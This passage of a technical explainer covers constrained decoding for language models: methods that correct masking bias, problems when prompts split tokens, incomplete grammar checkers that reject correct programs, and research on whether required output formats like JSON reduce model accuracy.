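All of these samplers need extra generation for each request. SHIM, a method by Özgü and colleagues, moves most of the work to a one-time training step. It trains a small classifier to estimate future validity from information the masking software already has.

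The software runs a parser, which tracks the structure of the output so far, and a lexer, which tracks progress through the current word or symbol. Suppose the output so far is an opening bracket followed by "bv", the start of an operator's name. The parser state hasn't changed since the bracket, but the lexer state shows that only the operators `bvand`, `bvlshr` and `bvor` are still possible.

The classifier for a grammar is trained on 1,000 outputs generated without a mask and replayed through the parser. Each token becomes a training example consisting of the parser state, the lexer state, the token, and a label for whether the finished output was valid. During generation, the decoder multiplies each allowed token's probability by the classifier's estimate of the chance that the finished output will be valid, then rescales the results. This is the correct next-token rule, except that h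 is estimated. Blocked tokens stay blocked, so the output still follows the grammar.

The estimate would be exact if texts with the same parser and lexer states always had the same chance of being completed validly. That holds in the five-bit example, where only the first bit matters. In general, the model may continue two such texts quite differently, and the classifier can learn only an average over them.

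On 14 grammars for bit-manipulating expressions, a version of SHIM using logistic regression reduced the average KL divergence from about 0.16 nats with masking to 0.04. The reported reduction across the versions that use all the features was a factor of four to five. Those versions took at most 1.25 times as long as masking, while ASAp took up to 20 times as long. ASAp was also further from the target than masking on average, but it was so slow that it was limited to 100 outputs per grammar. The logistic version was slightly faster than masking, at 2.5 seconds per output against 3.0, probably because it avoided openings that forced long endings.

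The correction can also distort the output more than masking does. On a query that joined two database tables, masking had a KL divergence of 0.25 and the logistic version 0.38. A reduced version that used only the candidate token reached 1.99 on another query, where masking had 0.08. The database had columns with nearly identical names, which couldn't be distinguished by a single token. Özgü and colleagues didn't measure whether the outputs solved their tasks, so SHIM's effect on accuracy is unknown.

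### Going back to an earlier token

*AdapTrack* corrects the bias within a single output by backtracking. It assumes every unexplored continuation is valid until the mask blocks it. Whenever the mask blocks a token, the decoder lowers its estimates of how likely the text so far is to lead to a valid output, then recalculates the probability each earlier token should have had. It keeps each earlier token with probability equal to the new value divided by the old one. If it rejects a token, it chooses a different one and continues from there.

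In the five-bit example, each 1 that the mask blocks after an opening 0 lowers the corrected probability of that 0, from 1/2 to 1/3, 1/5, 1/9 and finally 1/17. The chance of starting with 0 and keeping it every time is:

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/5 × 5/9 × 9/17 = 1/17

In the PyTorch example, the decoder keeps the first token "matrix" less than 1% of the time and otherwise tries something else. The guarantee is narrower than that of CARS because the proof covers only the continuations explored so far.

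Backtracking has the largest accuracy gains of any correction here, partly because its authors built a test around the problem. They chose 419 functions from TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, that have longer names in version 2 and no longer work under their version 1 names. The model had to complete a call to each function, and the mask allowed only names valid in version 2. Qwen2.5 Coder 7B gave the right name 7.2% of the time without a mask, 18.4% with ordinary masking and 54.9% with backtracking. Backtracking called the model about 58% more often than ordinary masking did.

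The gains are smaller on more ordinary tasks. In 1,000 real files that used these functions, the same model's accuracy rose from 35.6% with masking to 49.3% with backtracking. On HumanEval, a set of general programming problems, it rose from 64.2% to 69.2%. On MBPP, a similar set, another model called StarCoder2 solved 56.7% without a mask, 52.1% with masking and 54.4% with backtracking. The paper attributes the remaining loss to the type checker behind the mask, since the mask should never block a correct program.

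### Training the model under the mask

*GrammarRL* changes the model instead of the decoder. For each training input, the model generates three samples under the mask, and a beam search, which keeps several likely partial outputs at each step, adds a fourth. A frozen copy of the original model, run without the mask, scores each candidate on how probable the output is given the input and how well the input can be predicted from the output. Reinforcement learning then makes the better-scoring candidates more likely. Training requires no correct answers, and the trained model uses ordinary masking with no extra computation.

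This procedure doesn't aim at the original model's target distribution, and the paper doesn't report a measurement of the distance from it. The tests used three sizes of Llama model on translating English into sign-language glosses (written labels for signs), classifying scientific abstracts, and finding names in text. Scores were an average of 9.8 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than when the model without this training chose the most likely allowed token at each step. However, the model has to be trained again for each new grammar.

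One of their ablations shows that probability is an imperfect guide to quality. When they rewarded only the probability of the output, the smallest model's score for classifying abstracts fell from 38.4 to 28.8. Using both scores raised it to 39.4.

The same paper also tests importance weights fairly directly. It generates ten masked candidates with the smallest model and selects among them by how well each one predicts the input, with or without the weights that correct for masking. The weights raised the score from 43.0 to 44.2 for abstracts and from 48.8 to 51.1 for names. For sign-language glosses they lowered it from 34.6 to 30.2, below the 33.9 that the untrained model achieved with a single masked output.

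## What happens when a constraint splits tokens or forbids correct answers?

Correcting the sampling bias doesn't help when the constraint itself causes the problem. Forced text can end in the middle of a token, which leaves the model to continue from a token sequence that was rare in its training data. A constraint can also reject correct outputs.

### Text that ends in the middle of a token

Most current models use byte-pair encoding to turn text into tokens. The developer builds the vocabulary by repeatedly joining the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often in a sample of text. Frequent words become single tokens, usually with the preceding space attached, while rare words stay in several pieces. To encode text, the tokenizer splits it into chunks, typically at spaces, and applies the same joins in the same order. The same text therefore always produces the same tokens, and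 the model learns from only one of the many token sequences that could spell it.

*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who types "Hello wor" into OLMo2-1B, a small open model. The tokenizer encodes this as "Hello" and " wor". The user presumably wants "ld" next, but the model gives that token a probability of only about 0.0005. The tokenizer always encodes " world" as one token, so " wor" followed by "ld" never appeared in the training data. After "Hello" alone, the model gives " world" a probability of 0.03, 60 times as high, even though the prompt contains less of the word. If the decoder always picks the most likely token, it continues "Hello wor" with "l" and then a comma.

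A prefill is still exact conditioning here, but on the tokens "Hello" and " wor", whereas the user meant to condition on the characters. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) traces the problem to this mix-up. For a prompt u and a continuation v, the probability the user wants is:

P(v | u) = P(text begins with uv) / P(text begins with u)

Each probability on the right is the sum of the probabilities of all token sequences whose text starts with the given string, including those whose last token extends past the end of u. For "Hello wor", the sum includes "Hello" followed by " world".

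English prompts mostly avoid the problem. Tokenizers attach a space to the word that follows it, so a prompt that ends with a complete word and no trailing space ends where a token ends. Chat prompts avoid it too, because control tokens separate the user's message from the reply. A prefill has no such separator at its end, so ending one mid-word or after a space can cause the problem even in a chat.

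### What the split costs in ordinary text

Earlier studies mostly cut text at arbitrary characters, which left it unclear how often real users would be affected. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are you going to finish that?*, looked for prompts that end at a natural break for a person but in the middle of a token for the model. They call this the partial token problem and studied it in three domains:

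- **Chinese** has no spaces between words, so tokens can span several words. Across seven tokenizers, between 14% and 25% of word boundaries fell inside a token.
- **German** builds long compounds. One tokenizer splits "Eigelb" (egg yolk) into "E", "igel" and "b", although the word consists of "Ei" (egg) and "gelb" (yellow). The share of boundaries inside a token ranged from 3% to 38%.
- **Program code** often has several punctuation marks in a row, which tokenizers merge. For six of the seven tokenizers, at least half of the positions after a punctuation mark fell inside a token.

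To measure the effect of splitting tokens, Xu and colleagues asked models to repeat a sentence or piece of code and supplied the beginning of the repetition. This beginning stopped either at a natural break inside a token or slightly earlier, at the start of that token. Although the task is trivial, accuracy was 61 to 96 percentage points lower when the prompt split a token. For Qwen3-32B, an open model, the probability of the correct next token fell by a factor of roughly a thousand.

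The models typically added an extra space, skipped a character, or chose a different word with the same meaning. Larger models did no better than smaller ones and sometimes did worse. Xu and colleagues suggest that larger models have learned more thoroughly how the tokenizer splits text, so they give the missing piece a lower probability. In translation and code completion, where several continuations can be right but only one counted as correct, accuracy still fell by 31 to 71 points.

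### Token healing and byte-level sampling

Token healing is the usual remedy. It removes the last token of the prompt and lets the model generate a replacement, with a mask that requires the new text to start with the removed characters. Given the prompt "Hello wor", it would remove " wor" and allow " world".

Token healing sometimes has to remove more than one token from the end of a prompt. Dagan, Synnaeve and Rozière (2024), in *Getting the most out of your tokenizer for pre-training and domain adaptation*, give the example of a prompt that ends in "https:/". Removing ":/" lets the model choose "://", but if the vocabulary has a single token for "https://", the software must remove "https" too. On HumanEval, healing made almost no difference to their models' scores with two ordinary tokenizers, but it raised the share of correct programs from 0.1% to 18.8% with a tokenizer whose tokens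 could span spaces and line breaks.

Going back too many tokens can slightly reduce accuracy. Hayase and colleagues cut English documents at random characters and had OLMo2-1B predict the next character. Accuracy was 29.5% without going back, 71.6% after going back one token, 76.3% after two and 75.4% after four. They think the decline after two tokens comes from the model spelling out the removed text in unusual tokens.

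Their own method, ByteSampler, avoids having to choose a distance by building a tree of all the token sequences that cover the prompt, in which only the last token may extend past the end. It checks neighbouring pairs of tokens to find and discard sequences that the tokenizer would never produce. The model then scores the remaining sequences, and the sampler picks one in proportion to its probability. The model can then continue as usual, because the text now ends at a token boundary sampled from the model.

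The tree stays small because only the last few characters of a prompt can belong to more than one token sequence. On average, the method needed 0.72 more tokens of computation per prompt than ordinary encoding. The method matches the formula above except for the small probability that the model assigns to sequences the tokenizer would never produce.

Xu and colleagues compared both remedies on the repetition task. These are the results for Qwen3-32B:

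| Prompt | Chinese | German | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends where a token starts | 93.9% | 89.5% | 88.5% |
| Ends inside a token | 15.4% | 16.4% | 5.1% |
| Ends inside a token, with token healing | 99.1% | 83.2% | 94.1% |
| Ends inside a token, with ByteSampler | 100% | 100% | 100% |

ByteSampler also reached 100% with every other model tested. It can score higher than the first row because the longer prompt contains more of the answer. Copying a sentence is an easy test, but ByteSampler also did well in the next-character experiment, with an accuracy of 81.6%. Its prediction loss was 0.87 bits per character, compared with 0.85 for the original model predicting whole tokens and 6.94 with no remedy.

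### Grammar symbols that don't match tokens

A mask can create the same mismatch throughout an output. A grammar describes text using its smallest symbols, called terminals, such as a brace, a quotation mark or a stretch of whitespace, but a single token may cover several terminals. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev, 2024) gave an early account of the problem and called such tokens bridge tokens.

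In their example, a model writing a JSON object has just started a new line. It would normally choose a token that combines spaces with a quotation mark. A naive mask, which accepts only one terminal at a time, blocks that token, so the model writes a tab instead. The output is still valid JSON, but the model would rarely use this layout, and the unusual choices continue through the rest of the object.

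Their method, DOMINO, works out in advance which sequences of terminals each token could cover. During generation, a parser checks which of those sequences the grammar allows next. If DOMINO looks far enough ahead, it blocks a token only when no valid output could continue with it. When Mistral 7B answered maths word problems in JSON, its accuracy was 41.5% without a mask, 30.8% with the naive mask and 41.8% with DOMINO. Without bridge tokens, such as a closing brace joined to a comma, Llama-2 couldn't produce a list of more than one object.

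Token healing doesn't solve this because it repairs only the boundary between the prompt and the generated text. A template that inserts fixed field names creates many more boundaries, and token healing leaves most of the inserted tokens unchanged.

### Constraints that reject correct programs

The naive JSON mask blocks certain tokens, but the model can still write the same text with other tokens. Some constraints reject the text itself. A constraint is sound if it accepts only valid outputs, and complete if it accepts all of them. Constraints for programming languages are often incomplete. A compiler checks finished programs, but a mask has to check unfinished ones, so someone has to write a new checker, and the full rules of a modern language are very long.

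*Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) introduced such a checker for TypeScript, a version of JavaScript whose compiler verifies that each value has the right type, such as number or text. The checker has about 11,000 lines of code, compared with more than 427,000 in the official compiler. It is designed to be sound, so it rejects a program unless it can establish that the program can be completed. It doesn't support using a function before its definition, programmer-defined types, or most imports.

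The 2025 paper reported that the checker improved every model tested. Qwen2.5 32B, for example, went from 79.6% to 81.8% correct on HumanEval. Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, tested the same checker on the same six models. They ran 159 HumanEval problems ten times at each of three temperatures, with and without the constraint, generating about 57,000 programs. Contrary to the 2025 result, the constraint lowered average correctness for every model at every temperature, and the difference was statistically significant in all but two cases. At temperature 0.1, Qwen2.5 32B passed 82.3% without the constraint and 72.3% with it.

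In the 2025 paper, the researchers wanted to estimate the effect of a checker that supported all of TypeScript, so they kept any program that compiled without the constraint and generated a new one under the constraint only if it didn't. The checker therefore couldn't break a program that already compiled. Biagiola and colleagues applied the constraint to every program. They also ran the checker on 4,231 programs that Gemma-2-2B had written without the constraint and that compiled, and it rejected 982 of them, or 23%. For a developer with an incomplete checker, it is safer to follow the 2025 procedure of generating without the constraint, running the real compiler, and applying the constraint only when a program fails to compile.

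A higher compilation rate didn't necessarily mean that more programs passed their tests. At temperature 0.1, the constraint raised the share of CodeLlama-34B's programs that compiled from 92.6% to 94.9%, while the share that passed their tests fell from 50.3% to 46.5%.

### A function the checker doesn't know yet

One HumanEval problem is to count the even and odd palindromes up to n. Without the constraint, a model wrote a main function that calls `isPalindrome`, then defined `isPalindrome` below it. TypeScript allows this, and the program compiles.

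The model starts the same way under the constraint. The checker accepts the letters "is" because a built-in function, `isNaN`, begins with them, but it then blocks "Palindrome" because no function named `isPalindrome` exists yet. The model completes the name as `isNaN`, which tests whether a value is not a number, and later defines an unused helper named `isN`. The result compiles but doesn't count palindromes. In other runs, the forced `isNaN` led the model to repeat itself until it ran out of tokens or time.

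This resembles the `matrix_rank` example, except that here the constraint excludes the program the model would most likely have written. At best, correcting the odds would favour programs that define the helper first or don't use one.

Biagiola and colleagues attribute much of the lost accuracy to runs that never finished. For Qwen-2.5-32B at temperature 0.1, 3.5% of constrained runs exceeded the token or time limit, so unfinished runs explain at most about a third of the ten-point gap. The rest must come from other failures, such as checker crashes and finished programs that gave wrong results.

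### A controlled test of completeness

The TypeScript results don't show what a complete constraint would have done. Biagiola and colleagues therefore turned to TOML, a simple format for configuration files, for which they could write a complete grammar. They then removed one feature at a time. All the removed features are optional, so a model could still express the same data without them. The table gives the share of 100 tasks, averaged over ten runs, in which the output exactly matched the reference:

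| Constraint | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-32B | Qwen-3-Coder-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 40.3% | 62.5% |
| Complete grammar | 48.1% | 41.3% | 62.5% |
| No comments | 48.1% | 41.3% | 62.5% |
| No dotted keys | 48.8% | 41.3% | 63.0% |
| No optional spaces | 33.9% | 29.2% | 15.7% |
| No space before the equals sign | 28.6% | 39.7% | 1.9% |

The complete grammar raised the smallest model's score by 54% in relative terms and the 32-billion-parameter model's by 2.5%. It made no difference to the largest model, which rarely made syntax errors. Banning comments or dotted keys (a shorthand for nested data) did no harm.

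Banning the space before the equals sign cut the largest model's score by 97%. Nearly all of that loss came from unfinished runs. With the ban, 97% of runs exceeded the limit of 512 tokens or 60 seconds, compared with 8% under the complete grammar. Biagiola and colleagues conclude that even decorative spacing carries meaning for models. Tokenisation may also play a part, because a space and the equals sign after it often form a single token, which the ban removes. But the ban barely affected the 32-billion-parameter model, which lost much more when all optional spaces were forbidden, so it is hard to predict which omission from the grammar will hurt a given model.

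### Adapting the model, or replacing the mask

If the checker can't be made complete, developers can train the model to write programs that the checker accepts. Biagiola and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-32B with reinforcement learning, rewarding them for any program the checker accepted, correct or not. On HumanEval, the share of programs generated without the constraint that the checker accepted rose from 72% to 92%.

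This recovered about half of the loss for the larger model. Its constrained score on HumanEval rose from 72.3% to 77.6%, while its unconstrained score stayed at about 82%. On MBPP, the constrained score rose from 70.1% to 76.3%, compared with 80.1% without the constraint. For Gemma-2-2B, the two HumanEval scores became nearly equal, but only because the unconstrained score fell from 35.7% to 32.8% while the constrained score barely moved, from 32.0% to 32.1%. The training problems came from the same two benchmarks, so gains on unfamiliar problems could be smaller.

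Even a complete constraint can force a model to write an unlikely program, because a mask can block the next token but can't change earlier ones. *Generative Compilation* (Mündler-Sasahara, Venev et al., 2026) gives an example in Rust, a language with strict rules about memory. A function stores a reference to part of a message as `tag`, changes the message, then tries to use `tag`, which Rust forbids. A perfect mask would allow the letters "tag", since they could begin the name of a function defined later, and would block only the full stop that follows. The model would then have to invent such a function, although the sensible repair is to go back two lines and copy the text instead of storing a reference to it.

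Their alternative sends the model compiler errors instead of masking tokens. While the model is still writing, a program fills the gaps in the unfinished code with placeholders and runs the ordinary Rust compiler on the result. If the compiler finds an error, the model can revise what it has written. Unlike the TypeScript check, this one is designed not to reject code that the model could still complete, but it misses some dead ends, so it couldn't serve as a mask. It also works with commercial models whose token probabilities aren't available. Across seven models and two Rust tasks, it reduced compiler errors and produced more correct programs in most combinations than compiling only the finished program.

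## Does a required format make models reason worse?

A required format can make a model's answers less accurate. Some studies found no measurable effect, while others found losses of more than 30 percentage points. The largest losses come from formats that leave the model no room to reason before it answers, and from long schemas that use up the token limit.

### The 2024 study and its critics

The debate largely began with *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which compared several ways of getting an answer from five models. The models answered in ordinary text, answered in ordinary text that was then converted, followed a request for a data format (JSON, XML or YAML), or used a "JSON mode" that the researchers assumed works by masking. The schema had only two fields, for the reasoning and the answer.

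On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, four of the models had these average scores across several prompt wordings:

| Model | Ordinary text | Request for JSON | Request for JSON with named fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3% | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5% | 87.0% | 23.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0% | 74.7% | 49.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.1% | 64.7% | 48.9% |

Asking for JSON did little harm to three of the four models' scores, but naming the required fields greatly reduced the scores of every model except Gemini. Answering in ordinary text and then converting the answer to the required format gave almost the same accuracy as ordinary text alone. On classification tasks, JSON mode often matched or beat ordinary text, and it clearly improved Gemini's choices among 49 possible diagnoses. Tam and colleagues suggest that limiting the possible answers prevents some mistakes.

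Some of the loss in maths may have come from replies that couldn't be parsed rather than from bad reasoning. About 60% of Claude 3 Haiku's JSON replies to the maths problems failed to parse, and its score fell by 63 points. When the researchers had a model repair broken replies, scores improved. But parsing failures can't explain GPT-3.5 Turbo's 27-point loss, because only 0.1% of its replies failed to parse.

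Another objection is that the 2024 study did not use comparable prompts for structured and free answers. *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes this response by Will Kurt, who ran experiments on the same datasets and found that structured generation improved the results.

Tam and colleagues themselves found a smaller effect with a newer feature that enforces a complete schema. GPT-4o-mini scored 91.7% on the maths problems with the schema and 94.6% in ordinary text. On a task that asks for the last letters of several words, it scored slightly higher with the schema (86.1%) than in ordinary text (83.1%).

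### Why the answer should come last

On the last-letter task, JSON mode produced much worse results than simply asking for JSON. Tam and colleagues found that every GPT-3.5 Turbo reply in JSON mode gave the answer before the reasoning.

One of their maths problems shows why this matters. Eliza earns $10 an hour for the first 40 hours of the week and 1.2 times as much for overtime, and she works 45 hours. A reply can put the same two fields in either order:

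`{"reasoning": "40 × 10 = 400, 5 × 12 = 60, 400 + 60 = 460", "answer": 460}`

`{"answer": 460, "reasoning": "40 × 10 = 400, 5 × 12 = 60, 400 + 60 = 460"}`

If the reasoning comes first, the total is already in the text when the model reaches the answer field, so the model only has to copy it. If the answer comes first, the model has to produce 460 right after the field name, before it has written any intermediate steps, and the reasoning it writes afterward can't change the answer.

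Write x for the prompt, r for the reasoning and a for the answer. The probability of answering a is:

Reasoning first: the sum over all r of p(r | x) × p(a | x, r)

Answer first: p(a | x)

The two expressions would be equal if they came from one consistent distribution over reasoning and answers. But the network computes p(a | x) directly, without working through the possible lines of reasoning, so they can differ greatly. Suppose a model writes correct working 90% of the time and then copies the answer from it correctly 98% of the time. It will be right in at least 88% of its replies, even if it would be right only 30% of the time when answering immediately.

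Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, tested a schema with no reasoning field. On 100 hard competition maths problems, GPT-4o scored 56% with free step-by-step reasoning and 17% when the prompt asked for a JSON object containing only the answer. Adding a reasoning field raised its score to 59%. Claude Haiku 4.5's score did not drop with the answer-only schema. The test did not block tokens outside the JSON object, so some models may have reasoned before writing it.

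Tool calls can cause the same problem. When Fan forced GPT-4o-mini to submit its answer through a function call, the model usually wrote only the function's arguments, and its accuracy fell from 60% to 10%. When the call was optional, the model rarely made it and scored 57%.

### What a model can't compute in a few tokens

There is also a theoretical reason to leave room for reasoning. Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025) prove in *CRANE* that a grammar with a finite set of outputs limits the problems a transformer can solve. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, have a fixed number of layers, so they can perform only a fixed number of successive stages of calculation for each token, however long the question is.

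Complexity theorists describe this limit with threshold circuits. These are networks of simple gates, each of which outputs 1 if enough of its inputs are 1. The class TC0 contains the problems that such circuits can solve when their depth stays constant and their size grows only polynomially with the input. The argument has three steps:

1. If a grammar allows only finitely many outputs, one of them is the longest. Call its length k tokens.
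2. Earlier work shows that a constant-depth threshold circuit can reproduce the calculation of one token, assuming limits on the precision of the network's numbers.
3. Joining k of these circuits multiplies the depth by about k. Since k doesn't grow with the question, the depth is still constant.

A model that must answer within such a grammar can therefore solve only problems in TC0. Banerjee and colleagues give the example of deciding whether a path of one-way links leads from one point in a network to another. The answer is a single yes or no, but the problem is among the hardest in a class called NL, which complexity theorists widely believe to be larger than TC0. If NL is larger, no transformer of this kind can answer every such question immediately.

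The limit disappears if the grammar lets the model write reasoning before the answer. Banerjee and colleagues prove that for any Turing machine (a standard mathematical model of a computer), some transformer with a fixed number of layers can imitate it by writing one token per step. For the network problem, the model could write a growing list of the points it has reached.

The theorem concerns questions of unlimited length, so it doesn't predict how many school maths problems a model will miss. It also doesn't cover schemas with a free-text reasoning field, which allow infinitely many outputs. Where the theorem applies, the limit holds for any decoding method, including samplers that remove sampling bias.

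Banerjee and colleagues also built CRANE, a decoder that masks only part of the reply. The prompt asks the model to put mathematical expressions between double angle brackets. The model writes freely until it produces the opening brackets, and the mask then applies until the closing brackets.

They tested it on word problems with variables in place of numbers, where the answer is an algebraic expression. The table shows accuracy for four of the nine models:

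| Model | No reasoning, no mask | No reasoning, mask | Reasoning, no mask | CRANE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27% | 29% | 29% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21% | 26% | 30% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 12% | 13% | 21% | 31% |
| QwQ-32B | 37% | 38% | 43% | 46% |

When the models gave only an answer, masking changed accuracy by at most two points for eight of the nine models and raised it by five points for Llama-3.1-8B. The low answer-only scores therefore come mainly from the missing reasoning. CRANE beat unmasked reasoning by 2 to 10 points, partly because it prevented malformed expressions. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it raised the share of expressions that parsed from 82% to 94%.

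### How much the request costs and how much the mask costs

Most of these comparisons change the prompt and the decoder together. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separated the two effects. They tested six open and four closed models with JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX (a typesetting language). The tasks were 500 competition maths problems, 198 graduate-level science questions, 500 logic puzzles and 500 writing assignments. Their schemas put the reasoning before the answer, so the order of the fields can't explain the losses.

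The format tax is accuracy with free-form answers minus accuracy with a required format. For the open models, it was measured in 144 combinations of model, reasoning task and format, with and without masking. Accuracy fell significantly in 72 combinations and rose significantly in 4. If formats made no difference, chance would produce about seven significant results, divided roughly equally between gains and losses. Losses were most common in maths, where 40 of the 48 combinations showed one. In science, only 7 of 48 showed a significant change in either direction.

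The table gives the average change in percentage points across the three reasoning tasks. For Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, masking was available only for JSON.

| Model | Free-form accuracy | Format request only | Format request and mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
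| SmolLM3 3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 |

Lee and colleagues tested the open models with and without masking to separate its effect from that of the format request. Both conditions used the same prompt, which included the grammar, examples and the task. The format request reduced accuracy by an average of 3.9 points, and masking reduced it by a further 1.6. Of 72 combinations of model, task and format, 39 showed a significant effect, and in 36 of those the effect was present with the request alone.

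Accuracy was 57.3% without the mask and 55.7% with it, compared with 61.5% for free-form answers, so correcting the sampling bias could recover only a small part of the average loss on these tasks. The mask did make the outputs more usable, raising the share in the correct format from 55.7% to 92.2%.

The loss seems to be connected to how the request changes the reply's length. About 71% of structured replies were shorter than the free-form reply to the same question, and the median difference was 162 tokens. Correct answers were most likely to become wrong when the structured reply was much shorter or much longer. This is only a correlation, and some answers would have changed anyway because the models sampled each reply at random.

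The scoring method also had a large effect. Lee and colleagues first scored the maths answers with a fixed program, which often missed correct answers surrounded by formatting, and measured an average loss of 10.1 points. When they used a language model to compare each reply with the correct answer, the loss fell to 6.6 points. About a third of the apparent loss had come from the scoring, which supports part of the criticism of the 2024 study.

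Writing quality also fell when the prompt asked for LaTeX. With another model as judge, Qwen3-8B's score dropped from 51.5% to 37.8%. Removing the LaTeX commands before judging recovered less than 4 of the about 14 points lost, so the judge's reaction to the markup can't explain most of the decline.

### Reasoning first and formatting afterwards

Lee and colleagues found that worked examples and more detailed descriptions of the format didn't solve the problem. It worked much better to let the model answer freely and then reformat its answer in a separate call, or to let it write private reasoning, usually called thinking, before the structured answer.

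Reformatting free-form answers in a second call significantly improved 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened 2, with an average gain of 6.8 points. In several cases accuracy was higher than with free-form answers alone, including by 8 points for OLMo 3.1 32B on the science questions. Changing only the format couldn't add correct answers, so the second call may have given the model another chance to solve the problem, or made existing answers easier for the marking program to find. The method roughly doubles the number of tokens.

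Thinking improved 43 of the 72 comparisons, by an average of 9.2 points, but it worsened 11, including 8 on the logic puzzles. Some of the gain came from more reasoning, since thinking also raised Qwen3-32B's free-form accuracy in maths from 84.4% to 93.7%. Lee and colleagues therefore also compared structured answers with free-form answers that also followed thinking. In that comparison, the average loss from formatting was at most 3 points for any open model on any of the three reasoning tasks. Thinking didn't help with writing, where the loss from LaTeX sometimes grew.

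Fan tested a single-call version by instructing the model to solve the problem in ordinary text, write a separator and then put the solution into JSON. This recovered about 80% of the accuracy that Claude Haiku 4.5 had lost under a long schema, and 87% of what GPT-4o-mini had lost. GPT-4o scored slightly higher with this prompt than with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, perhaps because the instructions were more detailed.

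Reformatting can still guarantee a valid output. Reddy and colleagues, who introduced the projection tax, have the model write an unconstrained draft, then generate the final output with the draft in context and a mask that enforces the schema. The model can still copy the draft incorrectly, but it no longer has to solve the problem while following the schema.

### Closed models and one collapse

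Three of the four closed models lost little or nothing when Lee and colleagues only asked for a format. GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast gained between 1 and 14 points on the logic puzzles, depending on the format. In a sample of the puzzles behind these gains, most free-form failures were real reasoning errors, so the template may have helped the models work through the clues in order.

GPT-5.4 nano also had the largest loss in the study. Its maths accuracy fell by 59 points when the service enforced an XML grammar, but by less than 3 points when the prompt asked for XML without enforcement. With the grammar enforced, the model filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." The older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7% with the same prompt and grammar, compared with 29.5% for GPT-5.4 nano.

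Enforcing a JSON schema didn't hurt GPT-5.4 nano's performance in maths. Lee and colleagues think the model's training for structured output concentrated on JSON and didn't carry over to other grammars. Masking can therefore do little harm on average even though a particular model fails badly with a particular grammar. Developers would need to test the exact model and grammar they plan to use.

### Why the studies disagree

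Yuan and colleagues found much less evidence of harm. They gave GPT-4o eight sets of questions in ordinary text, JSON, XML and YAML, with the same reasoning and answer components in each format. They also varied the role the prompt assigned to the model, such as detective or chef. They report that the format had no causal effect in 43 of 48 scenarios.

That number comes from only 24 combinations of dataset and format, which the researchers counted twice each, at two thresholds of statistical significance. Three of the 24 showed an effect at one or both thresholds. JSON lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 96.5% on a task about tracking objects that people swap, and YAML lowered it from 83.1% to 79.1% on judging whether code would compile. YAML raised accuracy from 94.0% to 97.7% on the last-letter task.

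A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove the format has no effect. One of the datasets had only 40 questions, so a change from 25% to 33% under JSON wasn't significant. On several others, GPT-4o already scored between 94% and 99%, which left few difficult questions where a format could do harm.

Their tests of other models look more like the results from *The Format Tax*. GPT-4.1's accuracy on the object-tracking task fell from 98.5% to 85.9% under JSON, while the reasoning model o3 lost no accuracy. Structured formats also lowered accuracy in 10 of 12 comparisons with small open models. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 84.1% to 60.3% under JSON, even when the researchers excluded replies that broke the format.

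Fan proposes that a required format lowers accuracy when a model has little spare capacity. On the easy GSM8K problems, no format significantly changed the accuracy of any of the four models. On hard competition problems, Fan used a long JSON schema with fields for an analysis of the problem, the known values, the approach, each step with a check, and the answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.3% with free reasoning and 88.7% with JSON, while GPT-4o-mini fell from 62.3% to 34.3%.

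Claude Haiku 4.5 seemed to lose even more, but the token limit caused most of that loss:

| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Token limit | Accuracy | Replies cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free reasoning | 2,048 | 88.7% | 0% |
| Long JSON schema | 2,048 | 52.5% | 49% |
| Long JSON schema | 4,096 | 81.7% | 9% |
| Long JSON schema | 8,192 | 84.0% | 2% |

A shorter schema with one reasoning field did not make Haiku reason worse. This explains most of the conflict with Lee and colleagues, who found no decline for the same model when they used a simple schema and allowed 8,192 tokens.

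The JSON format accounts for about 19 of the 28 points GPT-4o-mini lost, and the longer instructions for about 9. Fan separated the two effects by asking for the same detailed analysis in ordinary prose, and GPT-4o-mini scored 53.7%. The token limit doesn't explain the loss, because none of the model's replies reached it and quadrupling it barely changed the score.

Spare capacity is harder to measure than these results suggest. Sonnet and Haiku had almost the same accuracy with free reasoning but reacted very differently to the long schema. When Fan later repeated the test with Sonnet, its accuracy under that schema was only 60% and 63%. Fan attributes this to a change in Anthropic's service, but it still weakens the claim that stronger models are unaffected.

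In the other study, too, accuracy alone doesn't predict how much a required format hurts a model. Grok 4.1 Fast had a lower free-form maths score than Qwen3-32B (78.3% against 84.4%), yet every format raised Grok's score and lowered Qwen's. Differences in training probably matter as well, but the companies behind closed models don't publish enough detail to test this.

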